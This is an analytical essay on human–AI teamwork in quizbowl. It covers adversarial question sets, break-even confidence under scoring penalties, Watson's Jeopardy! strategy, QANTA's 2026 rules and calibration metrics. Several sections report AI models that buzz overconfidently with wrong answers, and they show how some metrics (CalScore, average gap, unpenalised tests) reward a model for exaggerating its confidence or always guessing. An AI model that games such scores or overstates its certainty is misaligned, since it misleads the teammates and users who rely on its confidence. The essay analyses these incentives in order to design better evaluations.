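A music question described rhythms and themes from several works by Clara Schumann. Human players tended to wait, while AI systems confidently answered Franz Liszt or Frédéric Chopin. Another question described objects in René Magritte's paintings. People often worked out "apple" about halfway through the question, but several AI systems answered "skull".

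Wordplay can make a question hard even when each fact is easy. One question in AdvQA, a set of adversarial questions that Sung, Gor and colleagues collected, is which play results from taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Both belong to the Seven Sisters, a group of American women's colleges, and taking four from seven gives Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. A model that can recall each fact may still fail to recognize that the answer requires subtraction.

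QANTA told writers that each image clue for 2026 must add information the text lacks. It also said that an expert should recognise the image, but that it shouldn't be famous enough to give away the answer immediately. Models may have seen well-known pictures in training, so its guide recommends cropping, annotating or redrawing them. If a question asks for the politician George Romney's religion, a photograph of him adds nothing because the text already names him. A better question would show him at a march and require players to identify the event before they could answer.

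The advice is inconsistent about how necessary the image should be. The guide says nobody should be able to solve the question from text alone, but the instructions to writers say skilled players should be able to buzz on the text before an image, which means those players wouldn't need the image.

It is also unclear whether images made the questions harder for AI, because QANTA's leaderboard combines scores on questions with and without images. Das and Provath's system came first even though it generated candidate answers from the text and used images mainly to check them. This suggests that the text often contained enough information to answer the question.

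### Whether the writers create the gap they find

Selecting questions because a model fails on them can make people look better than they are. In the earlier example of 100 bonus parts, a researcher who kept only the 30 that the model got wrong would find that the person got 10 right and the model none, although the model got more of the full 100 right. Chance adds to the distortion, because a model that fails once may succeed on a second attempt. Testing models other than the one the writers used, as the GRACE researchers did, reduces the distortion from chance failures, but the questions are still ones chosen to be hard for AI.

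Such a gap also shrinks as models improve. To track this, Sung, Gor and colleagues devised AdvScore, which they calculate for each question and average over a set:

AdvScore = *μ*(1 + *κ*)/(1 + *δ*).

Here *μ* is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. The bonus *κ*, between 0 and 1, is higher for questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. The penalty *δ* grows when experts differ in their chances of answering correctly, which may mean the question is ambiguous. A positive score means the question is harder for models than for people.

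TrickMe had the highest score of the four sets against the systems of 2020, but its score had fallen to 0.13 by 2024. Scores for Bamboogle (questions that take two steps to answer) and FM2 (claims to judge true or false) had been negative since 2022, meaning models did better than people on both. AdvQA's score fell the least, to 0.31 in 2024.

Part of AdvQA's advantage may come from who answered the questions. Expert trivia teams and online crowdworkers answered AdvQA, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. Asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person replied "No idea", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. Editors and players also removed poor questions from AdvQA, reducing it from 399 questions to 182. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so these scores don't show whether AdvQA is still hard for 2026 models.

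AdvScore has two further limits for someone designing a team task. First, its ambiguity penalty can reduce a score by at most a third, because *δ* can't exceed one half, so questions still need careful editing. Second, it gives each party a single skill level. If skilled people outrank skilled models on a set, AdvScore therefore predicts that they will do better on every question where skill helps, and every AdvQA question did receive a positive score. AdvScore can show whether a set as a whole is harder for models, but a designer who wants to know which questions favour which side needs something like CAIMIRA or a direct count.

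Gor and colleagues defend the tournaments' adversarial questions as a way to study reliance on AI. Questions that favour the AI test whether people will accept help, and those that favour people test whether they can resist bad advice. On one 2025 bonus about distances between capital cities, the AI teammates suggested Bonn and Brussels, and teams that had discussed the right answer, Luxembourg City, moved away from it. Researchers can't observe this kind of mistake if the AI is always right.

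This is a good reason to use such questions to study how people choose between answers, but it doesn't justify using them to estimate how much people would add to AI in ordinary work. AI failures may be less predictable there, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge. The mix of questions can also affect people's choices. A team that has just watched its AI fail on a music question may reject good advice on the next question.

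The 2025 questions gave people little advantage. Gor and colleagues classed 45% of the bonus questions as harder for humans and only 11% as harder for AI, based on accuracy gaps of more than 20 percentage points. Another 18% were hard for both, and the rest were balanced. At least one of a team's two AI teammates was right on 77.6% of bonus parts, and adding the humans' first answers raised this to 81.2%. The humans were right when both AI teammates were wrong on only 3.6% of parts. They would probably have added even less on questions not written to challenge AI.

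### Testing the questions before building the task

A designer can run a pilot to find out whether teamwork could improve accuracy on a set of questions. People and the model answer the same questions separately, and the designer uses the results to fill in the earlier table of who was right. The people should resemble the intended users, and the model should be the exact version those users will work with.

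Using another AI system in place of people is a poor way to find out which questions people answer correctly. QANTA's 2026 leaderboard measures how much a system helps a simulated player, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o mini. Das and Provath describe their system's 33.8% adoption rate as the share of its suggestions that humans accepted, but by the leaderboard's definition, GPT-4o mini accepted them. Neither this figure nor the system's 89.1% accuracy shows which questions people would have got right.

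For tossups, the designer needs a separate count at several points in the question, since both the person and the model may be wrong after the first clue and right by the last. Asking for a guess after every clue gives the most detail, but it is tiring. One of the fifteen GRACE players who did this called it "remarkably hard". Three or four stopping points per question would be easier for participants.

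The pilot also has to be large enough to catch rare cases. If people are right and the model is wrong on 4% of questions, a pilot with 50 questions will contain two such cases on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. With 400 questions, the average is 16. A designer who keeps the questions that only one party got right should retest them with new participants and another model run, because some of the first results will have been luck. An editor should recheck the questions that everyone got wrong, as they may be ambiguous.

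The final set should include some questions that people answer better, some that the model answers better, and some that both usually get right. Otherwise players could do well by always trusting the model or always ignoring it. When a new version of the model comes out, the designer can keep the human answers and collect new answers only from the model.

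## How penalties and prices set the confidence needed to answer

Even on well-chosen questions, a team has to decide whether it is confident enough in an answer to give it. Answering has a higher expected score than the alternative when the team's confidence is above the break-even confidence, which depends on the scoring rules.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and abstaining earns nothing. A player who is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is more than zero when

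*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, the break-even confidence is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point and 90% when it loses 9. A tossup awards 10 points and deducts 5, so *k*, the ratio of penalty to reward, is one half and the break-even is one third. A player who buzzes three times at that confidence will on average gain 10 points once and lose 5 twice.

Abstaining isn't always worth zero. If a right answer is worth *R*, a wrong one *W* and the alternative *A*, answering is better when

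*p* > (*A* − *W*) / (*R* − *W*).

Both formulas assume that the player's confidence is accurate. An overconfident player who applies them perfectly will still answer too often.

### What a wrong buzz costs

QANTA tells players in the 2026 tournament that the break-even confidence for buzzing is roughly one third if the opponents might still miss. That figure leaves out the bonus and the free attempt that the opponents get after a wrong buzz.

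Suppose a team usually earns half of the 30 bonus points, so a tossup and its bonus are together worth 25 points. The opponents are equally good at bonuses and convert 80% of their free attempts. If the team waits for more clues, it will win the tossup 40% of the time, the opponents will win it 50% of the time, and nobody will get it the other 10%. In a two-team match, a point for the opponents is as bad as a point lost, so the team should count both its own points and the opponents' points.

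| What the team counts | Right | Wrong | Waiting | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossup points only | +10 | −5 | 0 | 33% |
| And the bonus | +25 | −5 | 0 | 17% |
| And the opponents' free attempt | +25 | −25 | 0 | 50% |
| And what happens after waiting | +25 | −25 | −2.5 | 45% |

A wrong buzz loses 5 points and gives the opponents an 80% chance of 25 points, so it is worth −25 points on average. Waiting is worth 40% of 25 minus 50% of 25, or −2.5. The break-even confidence is therefore 22.5/50, or 45%. A threshold of one third would be correct here only if the opponents converted 45% of their free attempts, which is low for a team that can listen to the whole question.

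The result depends heavily on how good the opponents are. Against fast opponents, if waiting won the tossup only 15% of the time and lost it 80% of the time, the break-even confidence would fall to 17.5%. Against slow opponents, if waiting won 70% of the time and lost 20%, it would rise to 75%. An AI teammate with a fixed threshold of one third would wait too long against the fast opponents and answer far too early against the slow ones.

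### When the score changes the rule

Maximising expected points is a good approximation early in a match, but a team's goal is to win. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how IBM's researchers worked out the difference for Watson by simulating millions of games to estimate the chance of winning from any score.

On an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, a right answer gains the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so a player needs a 50% chance of being right to break even in points on average. Watson used a confidence threshold near this for most of each game. Many of the former contestants who played practice matches against Watson were surprised that the threshold was so low, and some objected loudly.

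The simulations suggested that the threshold should have been even lower, at 42% to 44% early in the game for the first player to buzz, because an opponent often scores when a player stays silent. For an early $1,000 clue, the researchers estimated that a right answer raised a player's chance of winning by 3.25 percentage points, while silence lowered it by about 0.96. A wrong answer lowered it by the sum of the two, 4.21 points, since the opponents could still answer. With these values, the second formula gives a break-even of 44%.

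Tesauro and colleagues nevertheless thought a 50% confidence threshold might have been prudent, because Watson was slightly overconfident near that level and its wrong answers often helped opponents work out the right one. If a clue asks for a university in New Jersey and the first player wrongly says Princeton, the next player can be fairly sure the answer is Rutgers.

Apart from such giveaways, an opponent's mistake is a reason for caution in *Jeopardy!*, because people tend to miss the same clues. A human contestant who was 80% sure at first should be only about 50% sure after two opponents have answered wrongly. According to the simulations, a contestant should therefore answer after one opponent's error only if their initial confidence was at least 67%, and after two only if it was at least about 80%. An opponent's mistake should lower a quizbowl player's confidence too, but the second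 team faces no penalty for a wrong answer, so it can wait until the end of the question and then guess.

Late in a game, the best threshold can change completely. *Jeopardy!* ends with a question on which players may bet everything they have, so a leader with more than twice the second-placed score can't be caught. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 before the last $800 clue, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. A right answer would guarantee victory. If Watson answered wrongly or stayed silent, the second-placed player would need to answer the clue correctly to have any chance. Watson's threshold was therefore zero, because a wrong answer would leave it no worse off than silence.

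In another game, a human champion had $12,800 and Watson had $23,200 after Watson missed a $2,000 clue. The champion had more than half of Watson's score, so could still win on the final question. Answering the clue correctly wouldn't have improved those chances, so the right confidence threshold was above 100%, meaning the champion shouldn't have buzzed even if certain of the answer. The champion buzzed, was wrong and fell too far behind to catch up.

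The same reasoning applies to the last tossup of a quizbowl match, where a team can earn at most 40 points from the tossup and bonus. A team leading by 45 has already won if it stays silent, while a wrong buzz reduces its lead to 40 and lets the opponents tie, so it should not buzz unless it is certain. A team trailing by 20 has to win the tossup, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter. It should buzz when its confidence exceeds its chance of winning the tossup by waiting, which was 40% in the earlier example.

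On some *Jeopardy!* clues, called Daily Doubles, one player chooses how much to bet and then must answer alone. Tesauro and colleagues analysed a past contestant who had $10,400 against opponents on $11,400 and $9,400, and who bet only $1,000. They estimated that this bet gave the contestant a 39% chance of winning the game after a right answer and 31% after a wrong one. Betting everything would have made those chances 70% and 3%. If the contestant was 70% confident of the answer, the small bet gave a 36.6% chance of winning, and betting everything would have given 49.9%. By these figures, betting everything is better at any confidence above about 47%.

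Watson's improved strategies together raised its simulated win rate from 50% to 70%. The researchers guessed that adjusting the buzz threshold near the end of a game contributed only 0.5 to 1 percentage point of that gain, and that better betting and clue selection contributed much more. Quizbowl has no betting or clue selection, so a team can probably use a points-based threshold for most of a match and consider the score only near the end.

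### Paying to see the AI's answer

Under QANTA's 2026 rules, wrong answers on bonuses still lose nothing, but a right answer earns 10 points if the team hasn't looked at the AI's answers and 5 if it has. A team that looks and then abstains earns 1 point if nobody had the right answer. For each of the three parts, the team agrees on its own answer and then decides whether to look at the AI's.

Let *a* be the team's chance of being right alone and *b* its chance after looking. Ignoring the point for abstaining, looking is worth 5*b* and declining is worth 10*a*, so the team should look only if

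*a* < *b* / 2.

A team that is 50% sure of its own answer should decline help that would make it right 80% of the time, because it expects 5 points from answering alone and only 4 with help. A team with no idea of the answer should always take the help, since it expects no points from answering alone.

After looking, the team must choose between its best answer and abstaining. If the best answer has a chance *c* of being right, giving it is worth 5*c*. Abstaining is worth *n*, the chance that nobody had the right answer. The team should therefore abstain when

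*n* > 5*c*.

If the humans and both AI teammates all gave the same answer, *n* is 1 − *c*, and the team should abstain only when that answer's chance of being right is below one in six. If they gave three different answers that seem equally likely, *n* is 1 − 3*c* and the limit falls to one in eight. Disagreement makes abstaining less attractive because each extra answer adds a chance that somebody was right.

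The point gained by abstaining has little effect on whether a team should look at the AI answers. In 2025, neither the humans' first answer nor either AI answer was right on 18.8% of parts. Even a team that recognised every such case would gain an average of only 0.19 points per part by abstaining, which would raise the solo confidence at which looking breaks even by about two percentage points.

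Taking points away for looking at help rewards teams that know which of their answers are right. Suppose two teams would each get five of ten parts right alone and eight right with help. The first team knows exactly which five it has right. It answers those unaided for 50 points, then looks at the help for the other five and gets three of them right, for 15 more. The second team is 50% sure of every answer, so it never looks and expects 50 points. In 2025, when looking didn't lower the score, both teams would have got eight parts right and scored 80. Under the 2026 rule, the first team still gets eight right, but the second gets only five.

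The price therefore reduces accuracy most for teams that are unsure, which would ordinarily have good reason to ask for help. It is also high enough to affect a typical team. Gor and colleagues reported that teams in 2025 were 42.8% accurate before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% accurate afterwards. Under the 2026 prices, a team with those averages would have earned 4.3 points per part by never looking and 4.1 by always looking. Such a team could do much better than either by choosing well when to look on each part.

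A team's choice depends on how much it expects the AI to help as well as how sure it is of its own answer, so the choice doesn't measure self-knowledge alone. A team that is 35% sure should look if it expects to reach 80% with help, but not if it expects only 60%. Researchers would have to ask for both estimates to find out whether a team that declined was overconfident about itself or too pessimistic about the AI.

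The price of seeing the AI answers also makes the results harder to interpret. In 2025, researchers could compare a team's answers before and after advice on every part it played. In 2026, they see how a team uses advice only on the parts where it chose to look, which will tend to be the ones it found hard. Low accuracy after looking could therefore just reflect harder questions. Organisers could avoid this by revealing the AI answers for free on a random selection of parts.

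A smaller deduction for looking would still reward self-knowledge but sacrifice less accuracy. If a right answer after looking earned a share *f* of the full points, a team should look when *a*, its solo confidence, is below *f* × *b*, where *b* is its chance of being right with help. If that answer earned 9 of 10 points instead of 5, the team that would be right 80% of the time with help should look whenever its solo confidence is below 72%.

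### Telling models the penalty

Most tests of AI models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The break-even confidence is then zero, so a model maximises its score by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models confidently state falsehoods, since developers select and tune models to do well on such tests. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

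They propose instructions that set a confidence target *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake will lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This rearranges the first formula so that the designer chooses the break-even confidence and calculates the penalty from it. A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. Some human exams have worked in a similar way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

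A model can match its caution to the penalty for wrong answers only if the test states that penalty. Otherwise, a model that guesses freely will do well on a test with no penalty and badly on one with a large penalty, even if it could have adjusted when told the penalty. The test then partly measures whether the model's default caution happens to suit the scoring.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, with 4,326 short factual questions. They gave a share *t* of a point for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors, which produces the same break-even confidence. The models abstained more often as *t* rose, but not enough. When *t* was 75% or 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

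They also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring with no stated rule, this method lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, because some of the discarded answers were right. With a stated target of 50%, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55 on the scale where an error loses 1 point. A developer who looked only at the ordinary score would have rejected a method that made the model more reliable.

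A model may abstain more when given such instructions without using the number in them. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at several targets. At a target of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher target should raise it. The models barely responded to the target even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

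This makes results at a single target hard to interpret. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), eight newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were told they would score +1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". The paper acknowledges that the instruction also draws attention to the option of declining, and that one target can't show whether abstention changes with the target. Designers should therefore test an AI teammate at several targets to learn whether it takes the size of a penalty into account.

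Training can teach a model to respond to a confidence target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why an earlier attempt failed. The usual method has the model answer the same question several times, scores the answers and divides the differences between scores by their spread. If the answers include only abstentions and errors, this division makes a 9-point penalty look the same as a 1-point penalty, so the model has almost no way to learn that the target matters.

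They removed the division and reduced all the rewards at high targets by a common factor, so that large penalties wouldn't dominate the training. The second change doesn't move the break-even point, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't affect which choice is better. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstention rate increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90% on average.

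The alternative is to ask the model for its confidence and let software apply the threshold. A higher target will always make the software more selective, but the quality of its decisions depends on the accuracy of the confidence figures. When Moon worked out an adjustment to the figures on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, this method did worse at a 75% target than simply giving the models the option to abstain.

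### What the 2026 rules reward computers for

A quiz team needs an AI teammate that stays silent when a wrong answer would hurt the team too much. QANTA's *Computer Rules* (2026) require each system to give an answer at every decision point in a tossup and to state whether it commits to it. A correct commitment earns 10 points, plus a bonus of 3, 2 or 1 if it comes in the first, second or third quarter of the question, and another 2 if it comes at the first opportunity. The rules mention no deduction for a wrong commitment.

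If a wrong commitment ends the system's attempt, as in the live game, the system still has a reason to wait for a better answer. A system that expects to be right 90% of the time by the end can expect 9 points from waiting. A correct answer at the first opportunity earns 15 points, so the system should commit then only if its confidence is above 60%. At the end of the question, waiting is worth nothing, so the break-even confidence is zero and the system should commit to any answer that might be right, even at 5% confidence.

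According to the manual on QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* (2026), which still carries the 2025 label, a system gains 1 point for a correct buzz and loses half a point for a wrong one, in a simulation against recorded human players. Some systems on the 2026 board have negative tossup scores, which would be impossible without deductions. A buzz on the leaderboard therefore breaks even at one-third confidence, while the competition's written rules for ranking and prizes reward a last-minute guess at any confidence.

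QANTA also promises to report "calibrated accuracy", which rewards systems for holding back when uncertain, but only alongside the main score. Systems may also report a numerical confidence, which earns no points. In the live game, human players may see that number when deciding whether to buzz for the computer, and a wrong buzz carries the usual penalty. A developer who followed the written computer rules closely could therefore win points with a system that would be a poor teammate.

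## Deciding when to buzz, and measuring whether confidence can be trusted

To apply a break-even confidence, a machine needs its own confidence estimate to compare against it. In quizbowl programs, a guesser usually produces an answer and a confidence after each new piece of the question, and a buzzer determines whether to commit to that answer. According to QANTA's *Computer Teams*, systems that entrants build with QANTA's online tools still work this way. The language model outputs an answer and a confidence, and separate settings, such as a threshold, determine when to buzz.

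### The guesser and the buzzer

The simplest buzzer buzzes as soon as confidence passes a fixed threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues tried this with neural network guessers of the late 2010s, and it worked badly because the top guess's score often exceeded its chance of being right. They replaced the threshold with a second network, which learned from past questions to predict whether the guesser's current answer was correct. It used the scores of the ten best guesses, the gaps between them and how they had changed since earlier clues.

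The changes help because a single score doesn't show whether the guesser has been switching answers. If its score for Hernando de Soto has risen steadily over three clues, the answer is probably right. But if the guesser has switched from Muhammad Yunus to Adam Smith to de Soto, it may be wrong again, even if the latest score is just as high.

The second network buzzed when it estimated that the guess had more than a 50% chance of being correct. Rodriguez and colleagues call this strategy "locally optimal" because it ignores the opponents. A buzzer that could predict an opponent's mistake would sometimes hold back a correct answer, let the opponent lose 5 points, and then buzz.

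On test questions, the network chose correctly between buzzing and waiting more than 80% of the time, but this didn't translate directly into good play, because a buzzer makes many decisions per question and one premature buzz ends its chances. Suppose the guesser is wrong at the first ten decision points and the buzzer has a 5% chance of wrongly buzzing at each. If those errors are independent, the buzzer will buzz too early on about 40% of such questions.

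### Where the confidence comes from

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. A developer can calculate a model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Sung and colleagues used both methods in GRACE, their comparison of people and models on adversarial questions.

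Suppose a model writes "Hernando de Soto" as three tokens. It gives the first a probability of 40% and the other two 99% each, because the rest of the name is easy to predict after "Hernando". Multiplying the three probabilities gives a confidence of 39%, but averaging them gives 79%. Sung and colleagues used the average to measure calibration and the equivalent of the product to decide when models buzzed. Some of the overconfidence they measured from token probabilities may therefore come from the averaging.

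Token probabilities can also make a model look less confident than it is. They measure how likely the model is to write particular words, so a model that might write either "Vermeer" or "Johannes Vermeer" divides its probability between two correct answers. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number avoids this problem, but the model has to produce a sensible number.

### Setting a threshold from human play

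Sung and colleagues chose each model's threshold using expected wins, a measure that Rodriguez and colleagues devised. It estimates how often a system would answer correctly before an average player. A correct buzz scores the share of players who, in records of past games, had not yet answered correctly by that point in the question. A wrong buzz scores zero, and the system's overall score is the average across all questions.

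Rodriguez and colleagues fitted a curve to these shares. The formula they printed gives zero at the start of a question, although their text says the value should be highest there. It appears to lack a constant of 1. With that constant, the value of a correct buzz after a fraction *t* of the question is

*w*(*t*) = 1 + 0.0775*t* − 1.278*t*² + 0.588*t*³.

A correct buzz is then worth 0.79 halfway through the question, 0.59 after three quarters and 0.39 at the end. The last figure fits the average player's accuracy of about 60%.

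Suppose a system with a low threshold buzzes halfway through each question and is right 60% of the time. With a high threshold, it buzzes three quarters of the way through and is right 80% of the time. The low threshold scores slightly better on expected wins, 0.476 to 0.470, but this measure deducts nothing for wrong buzzes. With 10 points for a right answer and a 5-point penalty for a wrong one, the low threshold earns about 3.2 points per question and the high one 4.1. QANTA's leaderboard avoids this flaw by deducting points for wrong buzzes.

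For GRACE, the GPT models buzzed when the sum of their log probabilities exceeded −0.03, or a probability of about 97%. For Mistral, the threshold was −0.05, or about 95%. Sung and colleagues had chosen these seemingly cautious thresholds using ordinary quizbowl questions, not adversarial ones.

### People against models in GRACE

Sung and colleagues held three competitions in 2024, at MIT, at Berkeley and online. Seventeen human teams played against each other and against GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Of the 93 matches, 55 were between people and a model and 38 were between two human teams. The researchers determined in advance where in each question a model would buzz, and a moderator stopped reading at that point. The matches used the 243 GRACE questions and produced 1,749 records of when teams buzzed and whether they were right.

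The models were most overconfident early in questions. On a tossup asking for Vincent van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o buzzed during the second sentence, after a clue about a Japanese print in the background of one of them. It answered "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while a human team waited for more clues and earned 10. On a question about the treatise *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". No human player gave an answer that far from the subject.

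GPT-4o and GPT-4 made substantially more wrong buzzes per match than the human teams. The top quarter of human teams also buzzed correctly far more often, with a peak rate more than twice the best model's. Players noticed the problem, and one said that the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it.

Even so, the results in QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition* add up to 14 wins in 18 matches against people for GPT-4o, compared with 9 in 18 for GPT-4 and 3 in 20 for Mistral. GPT-4o also had a slightly better ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes in every subject than the human players as a whole. A model that judges its own answers poorly can still beat most opponents if it knows enough. The human advantage in the matches belonged mainly to the strongest teams.

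To separate knowledge from judgement, Sung and colleagues analysed responses from the fifteen players who had guessed after every clue and said whether they would buzz. On most questions, these players were more than 50% likely to buzz when they had the right answer, while the models were less than 45% likely. The players were typically less likely than the models to buzz with a wrong answer. As more clues appeared, the players became more willing to buzz with right answers, while the models became less willing.

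Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated than models, but the players never stated their confidence as a number. The survey therefore comes closer to measuring discrimination, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it gives good evidence that people are better at this. A lower threshold would have made the models buzz more often with both right and wrong answers, and a higher one would have reduced both, so no single threshold could have matched the players on both counts.

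These models are old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and the GPT-4o version from August 2024, and Mistral-7B was a small model even then. The results show that a model can have more knowledge than most players and still buzz at the wrong times, but they are poor evidence of how leading models of late 2026 compare with people.

### Calculating CalScore

GRACE also introduced CalScore, which penalises a model for being confident and wrong, especially at a point where few people know the answer. For one question, the formula is

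CalScore = 1 − *r*(average of (1 − *h*) × *g* × *c* over all clues).

Here *c* is the model's confidence after a clue, and *g* is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. The share of human teams that have already answered correctly is *h*. The function *r* converts the average to a scale from 0 to 1:

*r*(*x*) = (σ(*x*) − σ(−1)) / (σ(1) − σ(−1)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

It turns −1 into 0, 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 1. A lower CalScore is better, and zero is perfect.

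Suppose a model hears the de Soto tossup and first guesses Muhammad Yunus:

| Clue | Guess | Confidence | Teams already right | (1 − *h*) × *g* × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garment workshop | Yunus | 80% | 0% | −0.80 |
| "Dead capital" | Yunus | 60% | 20% | −0.48 |
| *The Other Path* | de Soto | 70% | 50% | +0.35 |
| Conquistador | de Soto | 90% | 80% | +0.18 |

The four values average −0.19, which *r* converts to 0.40, so the CalScore is 0.60. Without the adjustment for human teams, the error would be 0.47. The adjustment makes the score worse because the model was wrong early, when its answer might have misled people, and right only after many teams had the answer.

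The paper defines *h* inconsistently. It describes 1 − *h* as the share of people who have not yet answered correctly, as in this example, but it also defines *h* as the number of correct human buzzes so far divided by all human buzzes so far. Under the second definition, if the first team to buzz were right, *h* would immediately be 100% and the model's guess at that clue would get zero weight.

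Sung and colleagues scored six models, and all six had a higher error with the human adjustment than without it. They interpret this as a sign that models underperform relative to people, but the adjustment can also raise the error of a flawless model. A model that was right and 100% confident after all four clues in the table would have an error of zero without the adjustment and 0.17 with it.

### Scores that reward exaggeration

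A good measure of confidence should give a model its best expected score when it reports its actual chance of being right, but CalScore, where lower is better, can reward a model for overstating that chance. Suppose a model has one clue, no human team has answered, and its guess has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 60%, its CalScore is 0.18 when the guess is right and 0.82 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.44. If it reports 100%, its CalScore is 0 when the guess is right and 1 when it is wrong, for a better average of 0.40.

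This happens because the reward inside *r* is proportional to confidence. A model that is 60% sure is more likely to gain than lose, so it should stake as much as possible. The function *r* bends the scale too little to change the result. Whatever happens on the other clues, a model does best to report 100% when it is more than about 56% sure of a guess and zero when it is less than about 44% sure.

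A model that reported zero confidence after every clue would have a CalScore of 0.5. All six models in the GRACE paper scored worse, from 0.59 to 0.92. The models were often confident in wrong answers, but even a well-calibrated model could score worse than 0.5 on questions this hard. If each guess had a 30% chance of being right and the model always reported 30%, it would lose more on the wrong guesses than it gained on the right ones.

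The calibration score on QANTA's leaderboard has the same flaw. It uses the average absolute gap between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average gap is 0.48 when it reports 60% confidence and 0.40 when it reports 100%.

The Brier score, a much older measure from weather forecasting, squares the gap before averaging. For the same guess, which has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% confidence gives 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while reporting 100% gives 0.40. The table below compares the three measures for this guess. Lower is better in every column.

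| Reported confidence | CalScore | Average gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the true chance is *p* and the model reports *c*, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². The report affects only the second term, so the expected score is lowest only when *c* = *p*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

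The flaw affects real entries. QANTA's 2026 board appears to show 100% minus the average gap, so higher is better. Under that measure, a system that always reported 100% confidence would get a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Das and Provath's system answered 89.1% of bonus parts correctly and scored 88.2% on calibration, so it would have gained 0.9 points by always reporting 100% confidence. The other four leading bonus systems would have gained too. Another entry got no parts right and scored 100% on calibration, which it could have done by always reporting zero confidence.

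Developers who tune a system to improve such a figure will push its confidence towards 0% and 100%. A human teammate then can't tell a guess that is 60% likely to be right from one that is almost certainly right.

### Calibration without discrimination

A model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that knows a great deal can also be calibrated and still report confidence that is useless for deciding when to buzz. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first reports 70% confidence every time, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The second is also calibrated, but it reports 95% on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right, and reports 32.5% on the other 40 and gets 13 right.

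Both models have an expected calibration error of zero, so this common measure doesn't distinguish them. It sorts answers by confidence into groups, usually ten, and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right. It then averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight.

Only the second model helps a team decide when to buzz. In the earlier match example, a right buzz was worth 25 points, a wrong one −25 and waiting −2.5, so the break-even confidence was 45%. The first model would buzz on all 100 questions and earn 1,000 points. The second would buzz on 60 and wait on 40, earning 1,250 points. The second model also has a better Brier score, 0.12 compared with 0.21, because the score measures both calibration and discrimination.

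Researchers can measure discrimination separately by computing how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The first model scores 50%, the same as chance, and the second scores 86%.

Discrimination alone isn't enough to make a fixed threshold work either. Suppose a third model sorts its answers exactly as the second does, but reports 99% instead of 95% and 90% instead of 32.5%. It would buzz on everything and earn 1,000 points. A designer with records of the model's past answers can fix this by replacing each reported confidence with the share of answers at that confidence that were right. No such correction can help the first model, because it reports the same confidence for every answer.

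The correction matters more when a team includes several AI models, because the same reported confidence may correspond to different accuracy in each. Suppose one model reports 90% confidence in its answer to a bonus and another reports 75% in a different answer. If the first is right on only 60% of the answers it gives at 90%, and the second is right on 75% of those it gives at 75%, the second model's answer is more likely to be correct. A human player who sees only the two reported numbers will tend to choose the first model's answer.

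GRACE shows that a model's measured calibration depends heavily on how its confidence is obtained. For GPT-4o, expected calibration error was 0.22 for stated confidence and 0.35 for token probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, stated confidence was much worse, at 0.69 against 0.40 for token probabilities. Neither method was best for all six models, so a designer has to test each model with the prompt and kind of question the team will use. Even with corrected confidence, following the more confident party can fail when the parties' answers are related, as in the earlier example of 22 questions.

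### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the company Artificial Analysis, tests models' factual knowledge of subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without searching for information, and the main score penalises wrong answers but not abstentions.

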